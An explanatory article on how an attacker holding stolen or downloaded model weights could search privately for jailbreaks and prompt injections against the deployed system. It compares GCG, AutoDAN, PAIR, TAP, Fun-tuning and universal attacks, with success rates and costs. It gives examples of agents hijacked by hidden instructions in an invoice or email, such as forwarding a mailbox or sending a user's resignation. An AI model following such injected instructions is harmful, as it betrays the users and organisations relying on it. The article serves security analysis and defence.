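# Using stolen model weights to attack the deployed AI system they came from

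## What does stealing a model's weights give someone who wants to attack the model itself?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the fixed set of calculations that uses those numbers, they determine how the model responds to an input. Large models have billions of weights, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main products on servers they control and sell only the models' answers. Someone who copies the weights of such a closed model gets a second model that behaves the same way, while the original keeps running as before.

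Public discussion of stolen model weights mostly concerns what the thief could do with the copy. A narrower danger is that the thief could study the copy to find inputs that make the original fail where other people rely on it, such as in a company, a ministry or an armed force.

### The working vocabulary

A deployed AI system usually includes more than the model. It also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), filters that screen inputs and outputs, tools, logs and access rules. For example, a ministry might use an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and drafts replies. The assistant is an agent because it carries out tasks by calling tools, in this case the mail program. A copy of the model's weights would not include the filters or logs, which belong to the ministry or its contractor.

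Someone who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs has black-box access, as every subscriber to a public chatbot does. White-box access means having the weights, which lets someone run the model privately and read its internal states. For example, a researcher can download an open-weight model and record which numbers inside it change when it refuses a request.

Above all, the weights let an attacker calculate gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input or the weights would most change a chosen output. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the output $y$ to the input $x$. In training, the developer holds the example fixed and adjusts the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to make the wanted output more likely. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, picks an output $y^*$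 that the developer trained the model to avoid, and calculates $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the direction of change in $x$ that would raise $\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ fastest. For an image, this gradient shows whether to make each pixel lighter or darker and how much that pixel matters. Words cannot be changed in small steps, so for text the attacker can only use the gradient to find promising substitutions, and then has to try them. An outsider with black-box access cannot calculate these gradients and can at best estimate them from a great many replies.

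An adversarial input is text, an image or sound designed to make a model err in a way the attacker chose. An attacker might alter a photograph of a lorry, too faintly for a person to notice, so that an image model labels it a bus. In a jailbreak, the user gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by wrapping a request for weapons advice in a piece of fiction. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model agent reads, and the agent follows them without the attacker ever talking to it. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type that tells a ministry's assistant to forward its mailbox. Researchers measure all these attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal.

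An attacker who cannot inspect the target's internals can build the attack on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or system other than the one it was built on, as when a prompt worked out on a downloaded model also defeats a commercial chatbot. Stolen weights make an unusually close surrogate, but the attack still has to transfer, because the target is a whole system and the thief has only the model at its core. The stolen model may also differ from the one in the deployed system. Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a task or a behaviour, and the version they start from is called the base model. If the ministry's assistant is a fine-tuned version of a commercial base model, a thief who took the base model has a model that is similar but not identical to the one the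 ministry uses.

### From theft to attack in four steps

The thief has to obtain the weights, search offline for inputs that make the model fail, test those inputs on the stolen copy, and then use them against the deployed system. Each step can fail for its own reasons.

The research organisation RAND (2024) has published the fullest public treatment of how someone might obtain weights, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, including unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-in, and rates how feasible each is for attackers at five levels of resources. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for the top two levels, the highest of which is well-funded state operations. Most of the others are common methods of computer crime. The weights of a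 leading model take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights, because many more people need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. RAND also thinks it might be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The theft could also fail if the thief takes an unfinished or superseded version, which may differ from the one in service.

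Searching offline takes hardware and skill. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of GPT-4's generation costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, a million trials of a thousand tokens each would cost under $5,000, against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Calculating gradients takes a few times more computation per input and needs more memory, so the actual cost would be higher, though still tiny compared with the cost of training. Banerjee argues in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the processors to compete on price. A private search needs only enough processors to run a copy or two. The search may still fail because of the model itself, which may have no reliable failures or may fail only on inputs so odd that a simple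 filter would catch them.

Testing should count as a separate step because an input that worked once during the search may not work again. Language models usually choose their replies partly at random, so the attacker must try each input repeatedly, vary the surrounding text and keep what succeeds most often. The attacker also has to build a mock-up of the deployed system, and the stolen weights are little help with that. Banerjee remarks that weights reveal the architecture but not much else. The attacker has to guess the ministry's system prompt, its filters and the permissions of its mail tool, unless they stole those too or can work them out by other means. If the mock-up has the wrong filters, a 90% success rate against it may not carry over to the deployed system.

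To use an attack developed on the stolen weights, the attacker needs a way to reach the deployed system. An account is enough for a public chatbot. For an agent, the attacker must get it to read a document. Reaching a government system on a closed network may be the hardest part of the attack. By then the operator may have updated the model, changed a filter or retired the system. Unlike earlier failures, a failed attempt at this stage also has consequences, because it leaves a record on a machine the defender controls.

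Much of the interest in this threat comes from the privacy that stolen weights give an attacker. The defender has a chance to notice the theft and the final attack, but in between, the thief searches for and tests attacks on their own machines. An attacker with black-box access has to send every failed attempt to the service under attack. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report their accounts, whereas a thief needs no account to run a stolen copy. CBS News attributes Anthropic's discovery partly to the company's oversight of the system its models run on.

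### What the public record shows about theft

Few thefts of weights have come to light, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story from the end of September 2026. The story covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and asked them to describe their protections. The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions.

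By 2024, RAND had counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Outsiders and insiders have also gained access to AI companies' secrets without, as far as anyone has reported, taking weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes several cases. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messaging. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code store, which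 OpenAI says does not hold the weights. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems claimed to have reached Anthropic's internal discussions of sensitive model details; Anthropic described the loss as business contacts and basic account records.

The closest recent case to a weight theft happened at Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company with more than 10,000 customers, which suffered two breaches in October 2026. In one, intruders used internal credentials to enter customer accounts, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of them, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the other, intruders came through an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October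 breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they accessed datasets and "other AI-related data", among other things, while Inc. Russia, also citing Fireworks, explicitly mentions model weights. None of the three outlets reports whose models these were or whether any were in service. Since Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, a loss of weights would matter mainly where a customer had fine-tuned one for its own product.

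According to Inc. Russia, the attacker started with an access key that one of those customers, the coding company Cursor, had given to Fireworks, then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. The attack involved no adversarial input. A thief who breaks into a host to copy weights may well find passwords and keys too, and these are often a quicker way into a product than spending months looking for text that fools its model.

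The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports a weaker reason for caution, an unverified claim by Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said in a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies and could take models at any time. The known thefts also give no evidence of what a successful thief would do next.

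### Copying a model by asking it questions

The copying that US agencies have described in most detail was done by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and did not involve stolen weights. In a joint advisory issued in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly went through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which got them past regional restrictions and made the traffic hard to trace. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities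 extracted from American models.

RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 routes because it covers mimicking a model as well as stealing the weights file. But distillation is much less direct help to someone planning to attack the deployed system, because it produces a new model that imitates only some of the original's skills. An attacker can calculate gradients on the new model, but any attack found that way still has to transfer to the original, as do attacks built on smaller models extracted from products. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies suggest providers watch for accounts in use around the clock, vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning they show, or quietly send suspects to a weaker model. These measures work against people who have to keep querying the model, but not against a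 thief who already has the weights.

### Who thinks anyone would steal weights for this

Most discussion of why someone would steal a model focuses on running it for the thief's own purposes. Khanna's letters are typical. He fears that theft by China could wipe out the American lead, and that a hostile group with an advanced model could endanger humanity. Neither fear depends on the original model still running.

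Someone who wants a stolen model to help with weapons or surveillance will fine-tune it until it stops refusing, but someone who wants to defeat the original has to leave the refusals in place to study them. Banerjee points out that stealing weights adds little if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months. That is true for a thief who wants capability. For an attacker, an equally capable rival model is a poor substitute for a copy of the target, and the copy stays useful for as long as the target, or something close to it, is in service.

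Banerjee's list of motives for stealing a model's weights includes removing the safeguards to misuse the model, selling it to another state, getting it before its release to speed up one's own research, and publishing it out of conviction. He adds that the model might copy itself out. He doesn't list attacking the deployed original, and the closest he comes is a footnote on attacks that might recover information about how the developer built the model. The omission means little, because he says he dictated the list in seven minutes and polished it for an hour.

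RAND's opening argument for protecting weights is also about use, since anyone who has them can abuse the model without restriction or monitoring, and without paying to train it. Where attacks on a running model appear among RAND's 38 routes, they are ways to steal the weights rather than uses for stolen ones. One route is a prompt that makes the system execute code, which a thief could use to get at the weights. RAND leaves out other prompt injections because they are less likely to be part of a theft.

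RAND's security guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, comes closer. It warns that weights, "if stolen or altered", can lead to "model replication, performance degradation, or targeted attacks". "Targeted attacks" may well mean the threat described here, but RAND does not explain the phrase, and because the sentence covers both theft and tampering, it is unclear which would lead to the attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics attackers use against AI systems, has headings for access to a model and for staging an attack. Help Net Security lists both among the headings that US agencies applied to the distillation campaigns. The sequence of gaining access and then staging an attack is therefore familiar to security specialists, but its place in a catalogue is not evidence that anybody has stolen weights for this purpose.

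The reason someone steals a model's weights may matter less to how serious the threat is than how well the later steps of an attack work. None of these writers argues that a thief would refrain from attacking the original model, and a thief can use the weights for more than one purpose. An intelligence service that stole a model to speed up its own research could, with little extra effort, have a small team search the copy for weaknesses. It might not think of doing so until it learned which ministries used the model.

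Some deployed systems are built on models whose weights are public, so an attacker can download the weights instead of stealing them and then begin the offline search. RAND observes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it has no value. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

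## How does an attacker search offline for inputs that make a model fail?

Whether an attacker stole the weights or downloaded them, the search that follows is an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an output that the model ought not to give, then looks for the input that makes this output most probable. In symbols,

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x).$$

As before, $p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers the input $x$ with the chosen output $y^*$. $X$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can deliver, and $\arg\max$ selects the input in $X$ that makes this probability highest, which is the finished attack $x^*$. The limits on $X$ greatly narrow the search. For an altered photograph of a lorry, $X$ contains only pictures that a person would still take for the original. For the ministry's mail assistant, the attacker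 controls perhaps one paragraph of an invoice, while the system prompt, the official's request and the rest of the mailbox stay fixed.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $y^*$ consists of the tokens $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, then

$$\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{t-1}\right).$$

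Search programs usually minimise the negative of this sum, which researchers call the loss.

The attacker also has to choose $y^*$. Using a complete forbidden answer would mean insisting on one of the many ways the model could word it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, targeted only the first few words of a compliant reply, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. But Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a model may open with agreement and then refuse, so a low loss does not guarantee a working attack. A person or another model still has to judge the full answers.

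### A classifier with three pixels

Suppose an image model decides between "lorry" and "bus" from just three pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1. All the numbers here are invented. The model's weights are 4, −6 and 1, and it calculates

$$s = 4x_1 - 6x_2 + x_3, \qquad p(\text{bus}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Every pixel in the original picture has brightness 0.5, which gives $s = -0.5$ and $p(\text{bus}) = 0.38$, so the model labels the picture a lorry. The gradient of $\log p(\text{bus})$ is $(1-p)$ times the weights, or about $(2.5, -3.7, 0.6)$. To raise $p(\text{bus})$, the attacker lightens the first and third pixels, where the gradient is positive, and darkens the second, where it is negative. The second pixel matters most because its gradient is largest in magnitude. Changing each pixel by 0.1 gives brightnesses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. Now $s = 0.6$ and $p(\text{bus})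 = 0.65$, and the model labels the picture a bus. The direction of the change matters, since lightening all three pixels by 0.1 would have lowered the probability to 0.35.

A real photograph has far more pixels, and their small effects add up. If 3,000 pixels mattered as much on average as these three, changing each by 0.0001, too little for anyone to see, would raise $s$ by the same 1.1. Unlike in this example, a real image model's gradients change as the picture changes, so the attacker changes the pixels slightly, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

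### From pixels to tokens

This procedure fails for text, where the attacker can only replace tokens with others from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives the number of candidate inputs as $|V|^{|I|}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $|I|$ is the number of positions the attacker may change. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and only ten changeable positions, there are $10^{50}$ candidates, far too many to try.

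The attacker can still calculate a gradient, because the model first converts each token into a list of numbers. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in those numbers, and swapping one token for another is a large jump, so a swap that looks good on the gradient may be useless. Two swaps that help separately may also cancel out when made together. The attacker could instead adjust the numbers freely and round to the nearest real tokens at the end, but the rounding can destroy the effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient methods on text brittle for this reason. Before the summer of 2023, some researchers had reported that they could not reliably break language models with automatic search.

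### Three families of search

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a short run of tokens to a request and improves those tokens in rounds. In each round it uses the gradient to shortlist substitutions at every position, runs the model on a sample of them to measure the actual loss, and keeps the best one. The researchers tested whether GCG could make two small open-weight chat models produce specific harmful sentences word for word. It succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Meta's Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in choosing which position to change before it considers substitutions, succeeded for 25% and 3%, and two other gradient methods never succeeded.

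GCG needs white-box access because it calculates gradients through the whole model. The inputs it produces are jumbles of word fragments, punctuation and code, which makes them easy to catch. A filter can measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and reject any input that scores too high.

Evolutionary search avoids gibberish by starting from text that people wrote. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to reword an existing jailbreak into a varied set of prompts, then scores each prompt by how likely it makes the chosen opening. The program keeps the best prompts, swaps sentences between them, rewords them and repeats the cycle. The result is a readable paragraph that passes a perplexity filter. Liu and colleagues use no gradients, arguing that gradients have no direct relation to the words of a jailbreak. But the method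 needs the model's exact output probabilities, so *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the white-box methods. Because the search starts from known jailbreaks, it also tends to stay near tricks that developers have already seen. In the figures that Nurlanov and colleagues collected, AutoDAN and GCG both had a 90% success rate on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 AutoDAN reached only 2%, against 44% for GCG.

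The attacker can also use another language model to run the search. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, PAIR. One model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success. The first model then reads the answer and the verdict and tries again. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded for 88% of tasks with an average of ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded for 56% with about 256,000. Because PAIR needs few queries and only black-box access, an attacker can also run it against a public service, although it failed against Anthropic's Claude 2.

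*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which writes several variants of a prompt at each stage and discards the unpromising ones before sending the rest to the target model. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of tasks with 28.8 queries each, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier black-box method. Much of the gain came from writing several variants, since success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when TAP could write only one at a time. Prompts from both methods read like a persuasive or deceitful request from a person, so a perplexity filter does little to stop them.

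All three families work on a private copy of the model, and the attacker doesn't have to choose one in advance. Other searches follow signals from a model's internal states rather than the probability of its output.

### One input for many tasks

An input that works for one request may fail for the next. This is awkward for someone who plants text in an invoice without knowing what the official will ask the assistant to do with it. A universal attack is a single piece of text that the attacker optimises over many tasks at once:

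$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta\left(y_i^{*} \mid x_i, a\right).$$

Here $a$ is the shared text, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ sample tasks, $y_i^*$ is the output the attacker wants in that task, and $a^*$ is the text that does best across all $k$ tasks.

Universal attacks take longer to find because the program has to score every candidate on all the sample tasks, which multiplies the work in each round by up to $k$. Text that works on every task is presumably also rarer than text that works on one. Zou and colleagues found it better to start with one task and add another whenever the text worked on all the tasks so far. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that GCG took about 1.5 hours on a single task and 21.9 hours for a universal version, while TAP took 0.6 and 2.4 hours.

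A string optimised over many harmful requests can also work on requests the attacker never tried. Zou and colleagues optimised one string over 25 harmful requests to Llama 2. It worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others. Surprisingly, both figures were higher than the 56% they got by optimising a separate string for each request, perhaps because a string that has to work on many requests can't depend on the quirks of any one.

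### How reliable gradient search is on text

Published success rates for GCG vary too widely for any single figure to mean much. For single requests to the same small Llama 2 chat model, Zou and colleagues report 56%, Nurlanov and colleagues 45%, and Chao and colleagues 2%. The studies used different tasks and different judges. Chao and colleagues chose a strict judge after comparing several with three human experts. In that comparison, the rule-based check from Zou and colleagues' work wrongly counted 23% of the harmless cases as successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that checking only how an answer begins gives consistently higher success rates than judging what it means. The same paper reports that GCG succeeded against a model with 20 billion weights, much larger than those in the early experiments.

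Success also depends on the target model. GCG's success rate is 90% on Vicuna, 44% on Llama 2 and 9% on Llama 3, according to figures that Nurlanov and colleagues collected.

The gradient may contribute little to gradient search. *May I have your Attention?* argues that the gradients in ordinary GCG add no significant value. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by replacing the substitutions shortlisted by the gradient with random ones. With the same amount of computation, random search succeeded about as often as GCG (42% ± 4 versus 45% ± 5), and Hofer and colleagues found much the same with agents. A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, and addressing that gap helped far more. When Nurlanov and colleagues kept a varied selection of the candidates the search had tried and checked which ones drew out full harmful answers, success rose to about 80%. Their random search still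 had to evaluate some 250,000 candidates and read the exact probability of the chosen opening each time, which is easy on a private copy.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of how much computation these attacks need. It reports how many arithmetic operations each kind of attack used before half of its attempts had succeeded, on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. For comparison, it includes a crude method that disguises the request in one of several ready-made ways, chosen at random.

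| Weights in the target model | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

*Average computation per task, in trillions of operations.*

Gradient search (GCG) cost the most at every model size, and its cost rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of the other two methods rose less than threefold. On the largest model, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 97% for PAIR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, though, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten rounds, and GCG makes small improvements over many more rounds.

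In one study, GCG runs took three to ten hours on a single processor for 200 tasks, or one to three minutes per task. By the study's formula, the work in each round grows in proportion to the number of weights. With the same number of rounds, a search that takes three minutes on a model with 8 billion weights would therefore take about six hours on one with a trillion. Larger models may well need more rounds. Even if they needed a hundred times as many, the search would take about 600 processor-hours per task, which an intelligence service capable of stealing the model could easily supply.

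Gradient search is still useful when another method takes less compute, because the two can find different failures. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had gone through extra safety training. The training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They attribute this to the extra training using attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. An attacker with the weights can run both kinds of search and keep the inputs that work.

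Researchers are also making the search faster and more effective. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient calculation with a quick estimate. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the gradient takes only about 2% of GCG's arithmetic and testing candidates takes nearly all the rest, so this change would save little arithmetic. Better search algorithms may help more. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote and tested search algorithms, mostly recombining parts of published methods. Given the same amount of computation, their algorithms outperformed more than 30 of those methods. A thief who can run such agents needs less expertise in designing attacks than researchers did in 2023.

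## How much does holding the weights add to querying the public service?

Anyone with an account can run PAIR or TAP against a public service, so stolen weights add only what an attacker can do with a private copy but not with an account.

| | Customer of the public service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | None | Exact, for any input |
| Output probabilities | None, or only for the likeliest tokens | Exact, for any output |
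| Internal states | Hidden | Readable |
| Number of trials | As many as the provider allows and the customer can pay for | As many as the hardware can run |
| Who sees the trials | The provider, which can close the account | Nobody else |
| Outer filters | Present in every trial | Absent unless the attacker rebuilds them |
| Version of the model | Changes when the provider updates it | Fixed |

### Gradients, probabilities and internal states

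For attacks on text, gradients look like the least valuable item in the table. When Hofer and colleagues attacked agents built on a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends methods that work directly on the text, including reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and is trained to favour those that score well. Against one defence, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96%. In an online contest for the same study, more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario without using gradients.

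Gradients may still be useful as a second search method, because they can find failures that PAIR misses. They are far more useful against image models. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that simple gradient methods broke those models' defences much more effectively than any person could.

Exact output probabilities may be more useful to an attacker than gradients. In the experiments where random substitutions matched GCG, the program still measured each candidate's loss and kept the best one. Some customers have been able to get a similar measurement without the weights. Researchers call this intermediate level of access grey-box access.

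*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used training losses from Google's fine-tuning service to attack its Gemini models. Google let customers fine-tune the models on their own examples and reported the training loss, which is almost the same number that an attacker tries to minimise. The researchers took 40 known injections, each an instruction hidden in something like a web page or a code comment, and used the reported losses to search for extra tokens to put around each injection. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. An attack counted as a success only if the model obeyed the hidden instruction without telling the user about it.

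| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The random search gained 16 to 19 percentage points by trying many variants and keeping whichever scored best. Using the losses added about 21 more points on each model, even though they were noisy and Google returned them in shuffled order. Someone with the weights could compute the exact loss.

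All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google did not charge for fine-tuning. They were slow, taking about 15 hours per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on 1.5 Flash. The search tested some 90,000 candidates per injection, at about 1,000 per request, though Labunets and colleagues describe the 90 requests as efficient.

Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the settings the attack relied on, so customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. OpenAI had tightened one of the same settings around January, before the researchers reported anything to it. Fine-tuning ended on the Gemini API, Google's standard service for developers, when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* attributes this to the model's retirement, not the attack,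 and adds that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, still supports fine-tuning. The researchers could not re-check Vertex's limits in April 2025 because of login errors.

Providers had already stopped returning most output probabilities with ordinary answers, which blocked an earlier grey-box attack. Each restriction makes the service less useful to honest customers, since developers use the same settings and numbers to train their models well. None of these restrictions would hinder someone who already had the weights.

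The value of seeing a model's internal states is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes giving the company's own automated attacker the target's full reasoning, which the model writes before it acts and customers don't see. OpenAI calls this access an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders but does not compare results with and without it.

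An attacker can learn a lot from visible behaviour alone. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) used a program to label each attempted injection as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored and to explain why, and a language model to rewrite the injection in response. Against an agent running Qwen3.5-27B, a plain instruction to do something harmful never worked. Disguising the instruction in ways people had used in a public contest raised success to 24%, and rewriting alone raised it to 18%. Combining the two raised it to 69%, with an average of fewer than three rewrites per target.

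### Testing in private

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can watch what the agent does. A stranger who emails a ministry an invoice containing a hidden instruction usually can't, and may never learn whether the assistant ignored the instruction or reported it. To get feedback, the attacker has to build a similar agent and attack that first. If the ministry's assistant runs on a commercial model, an ordinary account is enough to build one. The provider could see those trials, but the ministry would see nothing until the real email arrived. Theft adds most when no public service offers the model, perhaps because the developer made it for one government, since an outsider then cannot build a close imitation without the weights.

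An invented example shows the value of private testing. Suppose each attempt on a deployed agent independently has a 4.5% chance of success. The attacker then needs $1/0.045 \approx 22$ attempts on average for one success. However, 22 attempts give only a 64% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.955^{22} \approx 0.64$), and a 90% chance takes about 50. The operator could notice any of these attempts.

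Now suppose the attacker has 100 draft emails, of which 14 work 32% of the time and 86 never work. A draft picked at random still succeeds 4.5% of the time, since $0.14 \times 0.32 \approx 0.045$. With a stolen copy, the attacker can try every draft ten times, for 1,000 private trials. A working draft would fail all ten only about 2% of the time, so the attacker finds nearly all 14 and discards the rest. The emails the attacker sends then succeed 32% of the time, or about once in three attempts instead of once in 22. If each trial used 10,000 tokens, all 1,000 would cost under $50 at the price RAND estimated for a model of GPT-4's generation.

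The number of attempts saved depends on how closely the private test matches the deployed system. If only half of the selected drafts worked there, an attacker who picked a new draft each time would need about six attempts on average. If only 14% did, the average would return to 22 and the private testing would have saved no attempts.

The 4.5% is TAP's average success rate against GPT-5 agents in Hofer and colleagues' tests, across tasks that differed widely. The attacks never worked on about 86% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and someone who kept trying one of those might never succeed. Before measuring each injection's success, the researchers also refined it by querying GPT-5 from outside. The 4.5% therefore already reflects some discarding of weak candidates, and an attacker can screen candidates this way without the weights, as long as the provider keeps answering.

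A large number of trials does not guarantee success either. A Google team with internal access made 15 million queries to Gemini 1.5 in an evolutionary search for universal strings that would make the model disclose sensitive information. Labunets and colleagues report that, by Google's figures, the strings worked between 0% and 9% of the time. Labunets and colleagues had an easier task because they optimised a separate string for each injection. A thief could run a search as large as Google's, whereas a customer would have to pay for 15 million queries and avoid detection.

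Logs and account bans probably hold back an outside attacker less than one might hope. Labunets and colleagues say that their fine-tuning jobs looked no different from honest ones and that they never hit a request limit. The Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distillation allegedly continued for nearly two years by going through middlemen. But oversight also gives the developer information. OpenAI says that in its own tests it imitates techniques it sees outside attackers using. It cannot do this with failed attempts on a thief's own machines, which it never sees.

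The two remaining advantages in the table are weaker. Searching without outer filters makes failures of the model itself easier to find, but an attack found this way must still get past the public service's filters, which a customer's successful attack has already done. These outer layers can matter more than the search. When Chen and colleagues added a filter on the tools of an agent running a DeepSeek model, the success rate of their attacks fell from 47.8% to 0.4%.

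A fixed model lets the attacker repeat a test weeks later and know that any difference in the result is due to chance. Customers also get some of this benefit, because providers sell numbered versions that stay available for a while; Labunets and colleagues attacked two of them. A thief can keep using a stolen copy after the provider retires that version, but this only helps while some deployed system still uses the version or a close relative.

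On this evidence, stolen weights help a text attack most by letting the attacker run many tests that the provider cannot see. Access to the exact loss is the next most useful, and gradients are much less useful than either. Internal states could rank higher if reading them exposes failures that other searches miss. If anyone can query the model, the overall gain from holding the weights may be modest, because a patient attacker with several accounts can already do much of the same work.

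### Developers can search first

A developer has the same access to the weights as a thief, and has it earlier. OpenAI plans to use its white-box access, its knowledge of its own defences and its large computing resources to stay ahead of outside attackers. Fortune (2025) reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also promised heavy investment in automated red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

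OpenAI built its automated attacker to test the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can read pages, click and type for the user. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker then revises the draft several times before finalizing it. In one example OpenAI published, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

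OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. The company published no attack success rates from before or after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

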